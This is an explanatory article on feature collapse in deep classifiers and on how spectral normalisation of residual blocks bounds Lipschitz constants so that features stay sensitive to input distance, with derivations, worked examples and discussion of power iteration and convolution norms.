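# Spectral normalisation and feature collapse: how bounding Lipschitz constants keeps deep networks sensitive to input distance

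## What is feature collapse, and why does it make a network confident on unfamiliar inputs?

Feature collapse occurs when a neural network maps different inputs, especially familiar and unfamiliar ones, to nearly the same internal representation. The network then gives an unfamiliar input the same answer, with the same confidence, as the training examples that share its representation. Spectral normalisation is a training technique that limits how far each layer can stretch its input. Uncertainty researchers have used it against feature collapse since about 2020, arguing that it keeps different inputs apart.

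van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, coined the term for a problem that stood in the way of their own method, DUQ, which rejects an input when its internal description lies far from every known class. Neural collapse is a different phenomenon, in which, as *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarises the work of Papyan and colleagues, the training examples of each class converge on their class mean and the means spread out evenly.

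### What training for accuracy discards

A classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The feature extractor $h$ turns an input $x$ (for a picture, the list of its pixel values) into a vector $h(x)$, the features. The output layer turns the features into one score per class, the logits, and a function called softmax rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With a linear output layer, which has weights $W$ and offsets $b$, the probability of class $k$ is

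$$p(y = k \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,h(x) + b\big)_k .$$

The largest of these probabilities is the usual measure of the network's confidence. The input enters the formula only through $h(x)$, so the output layer cannot use any information that $h$ discards, and $h$ has to discard a good deal. For example, a wide residual network, a common choice for small photographs, reduces a 32 by 32 pixel colour image from 3,072 numbers to 640 features.

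Training determines which information the network discards. The standard loss, cross-entropy, penalises the network only for putting low probability on the correct label of a training example. van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a toy problem. Each input has two coordinates, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of the first, flipped with a small probability. The most accurate rule uses only the first coordinate, so it classifies the input (1, 1000) exactly as it classifies (1, 0), even though the second coordinate of (1, 1000) is about a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data.

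Whether ignoring the second coordinate is a defect depends on what it measures. A value of 1,000 should be flagged if the coordinate is a medical reading, but can safely be ignored if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet. We can't tell from the labels which case applies. Ignoring the coordinate may even improve accuracy, because classification is harder when the network also has to represent irrelevant changes.

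Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, trace the loss of information to cross-entropy. Minimising cross-entropy maximises a bound on the information that the network's outputs carry about the labels, but once a few highly predictive features determine the label, it doesn't require the network to represent the other features that distinguish the classes. To test how much the classifier can ignore, they built an invertible network, whose final vector retains all the information in the input, and let the classifier read only as many entries of that vector as there are classes. They then combined the entries read by the classifier from one image with the unread entries from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same probabilities as the first over the 1,000 classes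 of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A gradient-based search achieved approximately the same result on ResNet-152, an ordinary non-invertible network. Because these images were constructed to agree in their logits, the experiment proves that images that look different can have matching logits, but not how often this happens with natural inputs.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for networks that learn from a single kind of data, such as medical scans. They suppose that each input consists of two independent parts, one that bears on the class and one that marks the domain (being an X-ray, for instance). If every training example comes from the same domain, a representation that suffices for the labels and is otherwise as compressed as possible holds no information about the domain. The theorem assumes full compression,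 which they concede may not occur in practice, and their measurements suggest that it does not. When networks for medical images had to detect handwritten digits as foreign, the false-positive rate was 53 per cent at the threshold that gives a true-positive rate of 95 per cent. Guessing would have given a false-positive rate of 95 per cent. The networks therefore kept some domain information, but far too little for a task that any person would find trivial.

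### A worked example

Suppose that class A clusters around (0, 0) and class B around (10, 0), and that the feature extractor keeps the first coordinate only:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_1 .$$

This loses no information needed to classify the training data. A sensible output layer puts the boundary halfway between the classes, at $x_1 = 5$, and gives class A the probability $1/(1 + e^{x_1 - 5})$, which is 99.3 per cent at the training point (0, 0).

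Now suppose the network receives the point (0, 100), which is ten times as far from the centre of class A as class B is and resembles nothing in the training data. Its feature is 0, the same as that of (0, 0), so the network assigns it to class A with the same 99.3 per cent confidence. Replacing the output layer would not help, because any function of the features gives both points the same label, confidence and uncertainty. The only way to distinguish them is to change $h$.

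Trained networks rarely map different inputs to exactly the same features, but mapping them to nearly the same features does almost as much harm. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trained a network on two round clusters in the plane and then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The unconstrained feature extractor squeezed the whole plane onto nearly a single line, and a marked point from a region with no training data landed on top of the features of one class.

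Replacing softmax with an output layer whose confidence falls with distance from the training data does not help if the features have already put distant inputs close to that data. A Gaussian process is one such layer. It predicts from the similarity between a new point and the training points, and reverts to a default when none are nearby. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, put one on top of an ordinary feature extractor for the two-moons problem, a standard test with two interlocking crescents of points. The model remained highly confident away from the crescents because the features had put those points close to the training data.

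Training the two parts together can make the problem worse, as van Amersfoort and colleagues show in the 2021 paper. The Gaussian process objective includes a complexity penalty that grows with the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix $K$, whose entries are the similarities between the features of the training points. For two points with similarity $k$, ignoring the noise term, the determinant is $1 - k^2$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ approaches 1. By the end of training, the data-fit term has levelled off, and the remaining way to lower the loss is to draw features together.

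### Unfamiliar inputs and how to score their detection

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a source unlike the training data. For a network trained to read handwritten digits, every image without a handwritten digit is OOD, so possible OOD inputs vastly outnumber the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shifts, which change how an input looks but leave its label valid (a cartoon cat instead of a photographed one), from semantic shifts, which introduce a class that the network has no label for. Under a semantic shift, every label the network can choose is wrong, so the only good response is to signal doubt.

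Detecting out-of-distribution inputs requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, by how each responds to more data. Epistemic uncertainty is high at an input unlike anything in the training set, and it falls once that input is added to the set and the model is updated. Aleatoric uncertainty remains, because a scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8 is ambiguous however many similar scrawls one collects.

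Softmax probabilities are a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ambiguous ones added, and tested them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probabilities spread over several classes, correctly identified the ambiguous digits. On the clothing it took arbitrary values, high for one network and low for another trained on the same data. They then measured how dense the training data were in the region of feature space where each new input landed. In LeNet and VGG-16, two older architectures, the densities for digits and clothing overlapped, which is feature collapse. In a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, they were separate. Because that network also has a different architecture from the other two, the comparison is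 better evidence that feature collapse occurs than that spectral normalisation prevents it.

Comparisons between detectors usually use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each detector gives every test input a score for unfamiliarity. Hendrycks and Gimpel, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), interpret the area as the probability that a positive case, here an OOD input, scores above a negative one. A random detector therefore gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.35 and 0.8, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) states the convention that a tie counts as one half, which matters here because collapse produces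 ties.

For example, suppose the network that keeps only the first coordinate receives the familiar inputs (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the unfamiliar inputs (−1, 100), (0, 100) and (1, 100). Any score computed from its features takes the same three values in both groups. Of the nine pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the three that share a first coordinate are ties and contribute 1.5 in total. The other six form three mirror-image couples, such as familiar −1 against unfamiliar 0 and familiar 0 against unfamiliar −1. Each couple contributes exactly 1, whatever the score. The total is 4.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.5. A score that used the second coordinate could reach 1.

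Li and colleagues found nearly this in a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the OOD inputs. Their detector computed the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how widely the training features scatter in each direction. It reached an AUROC of 0.537. Separating the training classes had not required the features that tell a dog from a cat, and the dogs landed among the cats in feature space. Scores that use the logits fail in the same situation, since the logits are computed from the features.

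It is harder to say how much collapse contributes to detection errors. For four networks trained on ImageNet, the same researchers trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from OOD inputs using the networks' features and labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. On the harder test sets, it could not separate them cleanly. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can miss a separation that a curved boundary would find. They also found a second source of error, unrelated to collapse. Even when features differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a general-purpose distance can obscure the difference by including irrelevant variation. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions most useful for a given OOD set raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the useful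 directions for one set did not carry over to others.

### Bounds on stretching and shrinking

In an unconstrained network, as Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, point out, the distance between two inputs implies nothing about the distance between their features. To rule out collapse, one has to tie the two together, and the Lipschitz condition is the standard way of doing so. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a number $L$ such that, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

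$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| .$$

The smallest $L$ for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of $f$, the largest factor by which $f$ can stretch a distance. The feature extractor is bi-Lipschitz if a bound holds on the other side too:

$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|, \qquad 0 < L_1 \le L_2 .$$

The upper bound makes the features vary smoothly with the input. With $L_2 = 2$, a change of 0.1 in the input moves the features by at most 0.2, so a slightly altered picture keeps roughly the same features. Mukhoti and colleagues note that without such a limit, features can be too sensitive to small variations, which harms generalisation and robustness.

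The lower bound makes the features sensitive to the input, so they must change whenever the input changes. With $L_1 = 0.5$, two inputs 100 apart have features at least 50 apart. The projection onto the first coordinate violates this bound for every positive $L_1$, because it maps two points 100 apart to the same features.

A positive $L_1$ rules out exact collapse, but if it is very small, distant inputs can still end up close together in feature space. At $L_1 = 0.001$, the points (0, 0) and (0, 100) may be only 0.1 apart there, well within the spread of an ordinary class. The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured in the input space. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022), spectral normalisation uses ordinary Euclidean distance, which compares pictures pixel by pixel. Shifting a finely striped picture sideways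 by a few pixels can change almost every pixel without changing the content, while pictures of a dog and a cat in the same pose against the same background may differ by less. A lower bound based on pixel distance therefore forces the network to keep the two striped pictures apart in feature space, but guarantees little separation between the dog and the cat.

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant does not by itself prevent collapse. The constant function collapses every input to the same feature vector, and it satisfies every upper bound because its Lipschitz constant is 0. The projection also collapses inputs, and it satisfies an upper bound of 1. Tightening the bound on the whole feature extractor would, if anything, encourage collapse, since with $L_2 = 0.01$, inputs 100 apart can have features no more than 1 apart.

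van Amersfoort and colleagues met the same problem in their experiments of 2020. On the two-moons data, a penalty that only discouraged steep changes left regions of unwarranted confidence far from the training points. A penalty that also discouraged flatness removed them, though the authors call their explanation for this speculative, since in principle the features could still collapse in directions that the penalty does not touch.

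Spectral normalisation caps the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input but sets no minimum. A network whose every layer outputs zero would satisfy it, so the cap alone does not guarantee sensitivity to the input. Liu, Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and their colleagues obtain the lower bound on sensitivity by applying spectral normalisation to residual networks, in which each block adds its own input back to whatever it computes. Their argument depends on that addition.

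## Why does bounding a residual block keep distinct inputs apart?

A residual block passes its input $x$ through a few ordinary layers, which compute some function $g(x)$, and then adds the result to the input:

$$f(x) = x + g(x).$$

The layers that compute $g$ form the residual branch, and the path that carries $x$ unchanged to the addition is the skip connection. A network made of such blocks is called a ResNet. *Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions* (Bartlett, Evans and Long, 2018) describes the weights of a residual block as encoding a departure from the identity, whereas those of an ordinary layer in earlier networks encode a departure from zero. With all its weights at zero, a residual block returns its input unchanged, while an ordinary layer sends every input to the same point.

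The addition requires $g(x)$ to have as many entries as $x$, so the argument below applies to blocks whose output is the same size as their input. Image networks usually also contain steps that shrink the representation, which the argument doesn't cover.

### The bounds for one block

Let $\alpha$ be the Lipschitz constant of the branch $g$, so that $\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le \alpha\,\|x - x'\|$ for every pair of inputs. The outputs of the block for two inputs differ by

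$$f(x) - f(x') = (x - x') + \big(g(x) - g(x')\big).$$

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Applied to this equation, it gives the upper bound:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le \|x - x'\| + \alpha\,\|x - x'\| = (1+\alpha)\,\|x - x'\| .$$

For the lower bound, solve the same equation for $x - x'$ and apply the inequality again:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \|f(x) - f(x')\| + \|g(x) - g(x')\| \le \|f(x) - f(x')\| + \alpha\,\|x - x'\| .$$

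Moving the last term to the left and combining the two results gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\|x - x'\| .$$

Suppose two inputs are 100 apart and $\alpha = 0.3$. The skip connection carries their full difference, of length 100, to the addition, and the branch adds a second difference of length at most 30. At that maximum, the outputs are 70 apart if the two differences point in opposite directions and 130 apart if they point in the same direction. The outputs could coincide only if the branch's difference had length 100, which $\alpha = 0.3$ rules out.

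To perform the projection from the worked example above, a residual block would have to send $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, 0)$. Its branch would then be $g(x_1, x_2) = (0, -x_2)$, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the branch can cancel at most nine tenths of the second coordinate. The unfamiliar point (0, 100) therefore lands at least 10 from the image of (0, 0), and 10 was also the distance between the centres of classes A and B.

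Bartlett and colleagues proved both inequalities in this way, as a lemma in a study of how deep networks train. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, derived them again to build networks that can run backwards. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, applied the result to uncertainty estimation. Their proposition allows $\alpha = 1$, although their proof assumes $\alpha < 1$. At $\alpha = 1$ the lower factor is zero, and the projection is a counterexample to any guarantee that distinct inputs stay apart.

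The 2020 proposition also measures inputs with one distance, which the paper describes as semantically meaningful, and features with another. The derivation needs the same norm for both, because the skip connection adds $x - x'$ unchanged to the difference between the features, and the proof needs its length there. Suppose the feature norm gives every vector half the length that the input norm does. Then $g(x) = -x$ meets the condition with $\alpha = 0.5$, yet $f$ sends every input to zero. With spectral normalisation, the shared norm is Euclidean, and the previous section described its weaknesses for images.

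No better factors are possible without further assumptions. If $g(x) = -\alpha x$, then $f(x) = (1-\alpha)x$, which multiplies every distance by $1-\alpha$, and if $g(x) = \alpha x$, the factor is $1+\alpha$.

The first of these examples contradicts the lower factor of $1/(1+\alpha)$ that Smith and colleagues give in an appendix. They credit it to Behrmann and colleagues, whose lemma gives $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the block $f(x) = x/2$ halves every distance, but the printed factor would guarantee that at least two thirds remains. The main theorem of Smith and colleagues needs only some positive factor, so the error doesn't affect it. Anyone who used the printed factor in a calculation would conclude that a block with $\alpha < 1$ always preserves more than half of every distance, which is false for any $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more.

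### Why an ordinary layer gets no lower bound

An ordinary layer computes $\varphi(Wx + b)$, where $W$ is a weight matrix, $b$ is a vector of offsets and $\varphi$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the simplest case, $x$ is a single number, $W = 1$ and $b = 0$. The layer's Lipschitz constant is then 1, yet it maps −1 and −100 to the same output, 0. Lowering $W$ to 0.5 doesn't help, because both outputs are still 0.

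Placing that second layer in a residual block gives $f(x) = x + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The branch still outputs 0 for both inputs, but the skip connection adds the inputs themselves, so the block outputs −1 and −100, which are as far apart as the inputs.

Without skip connections, twelve layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.95 each can preserve at most $0.95^{12}$, or 54 per cent, of any distance, and they may preserve none. A lower bound on the distance preserved would also require that each matrix stretch every direction by at least some positive factor and that the nonlinear function never be flat. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest stretching factor, so capping it ensures neither condition.

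### Stacking blocks

A feature extractor made of $B$ residual blocks applies them in turn. The second block receives two points whose distance is at least $1-\alpha$ times the original distance, and it preserves at least $1-\alpha$ of what it receives. Continuing through all the blocks gives

$$(1-\alpha)^B\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^B\,\|x - x'\| ,$$

which is the bi-Lipschitz condition with $L_1 = (1-\alpha)^B$ and $L_2 = (1+\alpha)^B$. If the blocks have different constants, the product of their individual factors takes the place of the power.

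The table gives both factors for 12 blocks, the depth of the network Liu and colleagues used for the two-dimensional experiments in their 2020 paper.

| α of each branch | Lower factor, 12 blocks | Upper factor, 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000000001 (10⁻¹²) | 2,213 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, inputs 100 apart are guaranteed to have features at least 28 apart after 12 blocks. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the guarantee is too weak to be useful, since it allows two inputs a million units apart to have features a millionth of a unit apart. To guarantee that at least half of every distance survives, $\alpha$ must be at most 0.056 for 12 blocks and at most 0.013 for 54 blocks.

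These factors describe the worst case, in which every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can. A stack of blocks with $g(x) = -\alpha x$ does this, so no general formula could improve on the product. A particular network may preserve distances much better. For example, with two-dimensional inputs, one block might shrink only the first coordinate, to a tenth, and the next only the second, also to a tenth. Each block has $\alpha = 0.9$, so the formula guarantees only a factor of 0.01, but together the blocks shrink every distance to exactly a tenth of its original size.

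### From capped layers to a bounded branch

The theorem needs a bound on the whole branch, whereas spectral normalisation acts on one weight matrix at a time. Lipschitz constants multiply when functions follow one another: if the first at most doubles a distance and the second at most triples it, the two together stretch it at most sixfold. Consider a branch with two layers and a ReLU between them,

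$$g(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The offsets cancel when one takes the difference between two outputs. The ReLU never increases a distance, because replacing negative numbers by zero can only bring two numbers closer together or leave their distance unchanged. That leaves the two matrices, whose Lipschitz constants are their spectral norms. If neither exceeds the cap $c$, then

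$$\alpha \le c \times 1 \times c = c^2 .$$

A cap of 0.95 therefore gives $\alpha \le 0.9025$. One block then preserves at least 9.75 per cent of every distance, and 12 blocks preserve at least about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ of it. The useful row of the table, where $\alpha$ is at most 0.1, would require a cap of about 0.32.

A cap of 3 gives $\alpha \le 9$, and the lower factor becomes $1 - 9 = -8$. Distances are never negative, so the inequality always holds and the theorem gives no useful lower bound. Liu and colleagues nevertheless set the cap to 6 for their 2020 image network.

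Collapse becomes possible when the cap reaches 1. For example, suppose the input is a single number $x$, with $W_1 = c$, $W_2 = -c$ and no offsets. For positive $x$, the branch computes $-c^2x$ and the block computes $(1 - c^2)x$. The block shrinks positive numbers to 9.75 per cent of their size at $c = 0.95$, which is the guaranteed minimum, and maps them all to zero at $c = 1$.

A network with a cap of 1 or more can collapse inputs, but it may still keep them all apart. For example, the branch $g(x) = 9x$ has $\alpha = 9$, and its block multiplies every distance by ten. The bound $c^2$ can also be far above the true $\alpha$, because one matrix may greatly shrink the direction that the previous one stretches most. If $W_1$ keeps only the first coordinate and $W_2$ keeps only the second, the branch is constant and $\alpha = 0$, whatever the cap. Behrmann and colleagues call this indirect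 control a drawback of their method and would rather limit a block's Lipschitz constant directly.

The exponent depends on the number of layers in the branch. Liu and colleagues write their branches with one layer, so $\alpha \le c$. The convolutional branches of Behrmann and colleagues have three, so $\alpha \le c^3$, and a cap of 0.9 gives a bound of 0.729. Extra layers tighten the bound when the cap is below 1 and loosen it when the cap is above 1.

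### Running a block backwards

Behrmann and colleagues wanted a single network that could classify images, estimate how probable an image is and generate new ones. For the last two tasks, they needed to recover each block's input from its output. The lower bound shows that two inputs can't share an output when $\alpha < 1$. The remaining steps are to show that every possible output has an input and to find that input.

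Given an output $y = x + g(x)$, the unknown input satisfies $x = y - g(x)$. This suggests guessing $x$, inserting the guess on the right and using the result as the next guess:

$$x^{(0)} = y, \qquad x^{(i+1)} = y - g\big(x^{(i)}\big).$$

The right-hand side changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in the guess, so each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\alpha$. The Banach fixed-point theorem states that such a process converges to exactly one solution from any starting point, provided that $\alpha < 1$. After $n$ rounds the error satisfies

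$$\|x - x^{(n)}\| \le \frac{\alpha^n}{1-\alpha}\,\|x^{(1)} - x^{(0)}\| .$$

For instance, let $g(x) = -0.5x$ and $y = 2$, so the true input is 4. The guesses are 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, and the error halves each time. Reducing it a thousandfold takes 10 rounds at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 66 at $\alpha = 0.9$. Inverting a whole network means undoing the blocks in order from last to first.

The condition $\alpha < 1$ is sufficient for this but not necessary. For example, the block $f(x) = 3x$ has a branch with $\alpha = 2$, but dividing by three inverts the block. Behrmann and colleagues tested trained ResNets with and without the constraint, using the iteration to reconstruct input images from the networks' features. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs, the reconstruction failed for the unconstrained networks and succeeded for the constrained ones, with no visible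 errors after 5 to 20 rounds. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, even an unconstrained network was invertible after training. An ordinary ResNet may therefore avoid exact collapse, but this is not guaranteed.

The successful reconstructions also suggest that the worst-case formula greatly underestimates how much distance real networks preserve. The CIFAR networks had 54 blocks with three-layer branches, so a cap of 0.9 per layer guarantees only that the blocks preserve a fraction $(1 - 0.729)^{54}$ of a distance, or about $10^{-31}$. If the blocks had shrunk the differences between pictures by anything close to that factor, rounding in the usual single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, would have erased them, and no iteration could have recovered the pictures.

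Invertible features don't guarantee that a classifier will be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, because it may use only part of those features, as in the experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues. The lower bound applies to distances between full feature vectors, so it helps only if the output layer uses those distances.

### What the restriction costs

A limit on $\alpha$ also excludes functions that a network might need. On the number line, a block with $\alpha < 1$ can't reverse the order of two points, because the branch changes their difference by less than the difference itself. A stack of such blocks therefore can't compute $f(x) = -x$. A single block would need the branch $-2x$ to compute it. Similarly, in higher dimensions, no stack can turn a figure into its mirror image.

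Depth can compensate for a small $\alpha$. Bartlett and colleagues prove a converse to the stacking result. On any bounded region, a smooth, invertible function can be written exactly as a chain of $m$ functions of the form $x + g(x)$, provided its inverse is Lipschitz and it doesn't mirror its input. The constant $\alpha$ of each branch is at most of the order of $(\log m)/m$, so going from 100 blocks to 1,000 lets $\alpha$ fall by a factor of about seven.

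The theorem concerns which functions the blocks can represent, not whether training will produce them. It also allows a branch to be any function with the required Lipschitz constant, whereas a real branch has a few layers of fixed width. No such chain of blocks can represent a function that discards information completely, so a classifier can only reduce the influence of a picture's background, even when ignoring it would be best.

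Behrmann and colleagues trained the same architecture with different caps to measure how much a cap reduces accuracy. For each cap, the table lists the error rate they measured and the guarantee the cap implies for 54 blocks with three-layer branches.

| Cap c | Bound on α (c³) | Guaranteed lower factor, 54 blocks | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 6.69% | 23.97% |
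| 0.9 | 0.729 | about 10⁻³¹ | 6.78% | 24.58% |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.93% | 25.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0007 | 8.71% | 29.45% |

The cap that barely reduces accuracy guarantees almost nothing about distances. Even under the strictest cap, which raises the error on CIFAR-100 by 5.5 percentage points compared with no cap, the guaranteed minimum distance between two outputs is less than a thousandth of the distance between their inputs. This hardly matters for invertibility, which holds for any positive fraction, but it does matter for uncertainty estimation.

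Liu and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in their 2022 paper. They warn that too strict a bound pushes each block towards the identity and leaves the network little room to learn, and they recommend choosing the cap by performance on validation data. A cap chosen this way may well be too large for the theorem to hold, so they aim to preserve distance only approximately, and whether a network does so has to be measured.

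## How is the bound enforced during training?

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard (*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, 2026). Spectral normalisation avoids this problem by handling one weight matrix at a time. At every training update, it estimates the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds the cap $c$.

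The largest stretching factor of a matrix $W$ is its spectral norm,

$$\sigma(W) = \max_{v \neq 0} \frac{\|Wv\|}{\|v\|},$$

which equals its largest singular value. Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix turns (1, 0) into (3, 4), which is five times as long. It turns (1, 1) into (3, 9), which is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ times as long, the largest factor for any vector. It lengthens (1, −1) by a factor of only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, the smallest for any vector.

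### Power iteration

A singular value decomposition gives $\sigma(W)$ exactly, but it is too slow to repeat for every layer at every update. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a cheaper method called power iteration. For each matrix the training program stores a vector $u$ of length one, which starts out random. At each update it does the following:

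1. Multiply $u$ by the transpose $W^\top$ and rescale the result to length one. Call it $v$.
2. Multiply $v$ by $W$. The length of the result is the estimate of $\sigma(W)$.
3. Rescale that result to length one and store it as the new $u$.

With the matrix above and $u = (1, 0)$, multiplying $u$ by $W^\top$ gives (3, 0), which rescales to $v = (1, 0)$. Then $Wv = (3, 4)$, and its length, 5, is the first estimate. The second round starts from $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ gives (5, 4), and its length of 6.40 is already a better estimate. Rescaling that vector to length one gives $v = (0.78, 0.62)$, and $Wv$ has length 6.67. A third round brings the estimate within 0.001 of $\sqrt{45}$.

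The method works because each round increases the vector's component along the direction that $W$ stretches most, relative to its other components. The vector (1, 0) is an equal mixture of (1, 1) and (1, −1). A full round multiplies the first part by 45 and the second by 5, so the second shrinks ninefold relative to the first. If the two largest singular values are close, the vector converges slowly, but this affects the estimate less because $W$ stretches both directions by nearly the same amount.

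Each training update changes the weights only slightly, so the stored vector $u$ is a good starting point for the next update, and the rounds of power iteration accumulate over training. Miyato and colleagues found one round per update sufficient, although one round from a random start would give a poor estimate. In a network with seven convolutional layers, the spectral norms they had set to 1 mostly stayed within 0.05 of that value, but two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training.

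The estimate can never exceed the true norm, because it is the factor by which $W$ stretches one particular vector and the norm is the maximum over all vectors. The true norm may therefore be above the cap. In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) trained with one round per update and a cap of 4, then ran the iteration to convergence on the finished network and found that some layers exceeded 4. For a firm guarantee, they recommend other norms, which can be computed exactly from the sums of absolute values along the rows or columns of the matrix. The lower bound for residual blocks also holds in those norms, as long as the same norm is used for inputs and features.

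### Capping a matrix or always dividing it

With an estimate of $\sigma(W)$ in hand, the uncertainty methods apply the rule

$$W \leftarrow W \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\sigma(W)}\right).$$

A matrix within the cap stays unchanged. For the example and $c = 0.95$, the factor is $0.95/6.71$, or about 0.142, and the rows become (0.42, 0) and (0.57, 0.71). The rule multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so the smaller one also falls, from 2.24 to 0.32. Clipping each singular value at 0.95 would have reduced the smaller one only to 0.95, but clipping requires the full decomposition.

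The first estimate, 5, would have given a factor of 0.19 and left a true norm of 1.27, well above the cap. If the weights barely change before the next update, the second round reduces the norm to 0.955.

Miyato and colleagues always divide by $\sigma(W)$, so every matrix ends up with a norm of 1, even if its norm was smaller before. They wanted to stabilise the training of generative adversarial networks, not to estimate uncertainty. Such a system trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces pictures and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator separates the two perfectly, its output can become flat around the generated pictures, and the generator gets no indication of how to improve. Normalising every layer of the discriminator holds its Lipschitz constant to at most 1, which made training more stable.

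Always dividing by the spectral norm is a poor choice for a residual branch, because it enlarges branches that training would have kept small, and this can cause collapse. In the earlier example with $W_1 = c$ and $W_2 = -c$, division would turn any such pair into 1 and −1, the values at which the block collapses.

Implementations also differ in which weights they store. Miyato and colleagues store the original matrix and use a rescaled copy in the network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues do the same with a cap in DUE, their 2021 method. Liu and colleagues overwrite the stored weights after each update in SNGP, their 2020 method.

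### Convolutions

Image networks consist mainly of convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture and compute a weighted sum at each position. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix with a spectral norm, but the matrix is enormous. For a layer with 160 input and 160 output channels on a 32 by 32 grid, the matrix has about 27 billion entries, whereas a 3 by 3 kernel has 230,400 weights.

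Miyato and colleagues therefore rearrange the kernel itself into a matrix, with one row per output channel, and normalise that matrix. The matrix generally has a different norm from the convolution. For example, if there is one channel and the kernel is a 3 by 3 grid of ones, the matrix is a row of nine ones, whose norm is 3. Sliding the same kernel over a large, evenly grey picture multiplies almost every pixel by 9, so the norm of the convolution is close to 9.

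The discrepancy arises because patches overlap. The rearranged kernel describes the convolution at one position, and the whole convolution can stretch an input at least as much as the rearranged kernel can. When a 3 by 3 kernel moves one pixel at a time, each pixel belongs to at most nine patches, so the squared lengths of all patches add up to at most nine times the squared length of the image. The true norm of the convolution therefore lies between one and three times the norm of the rearranged kernel. A nominal cap of 0.95 permits a true norm of up to 2.85.

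Miyato and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the norm of the rearranged kernel matrix and the norm of the convolution differ by a bounded factor. This hardly matters for a discriminator, but a factor of 3 per layer can push the Lipschitz constant of a residual branch far past 1. Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms for randomly chosen single kernels and found large differences every time. For a 1 by 1 kernel, patches don't overlap, so the rearranged matrix gives the exact norm.

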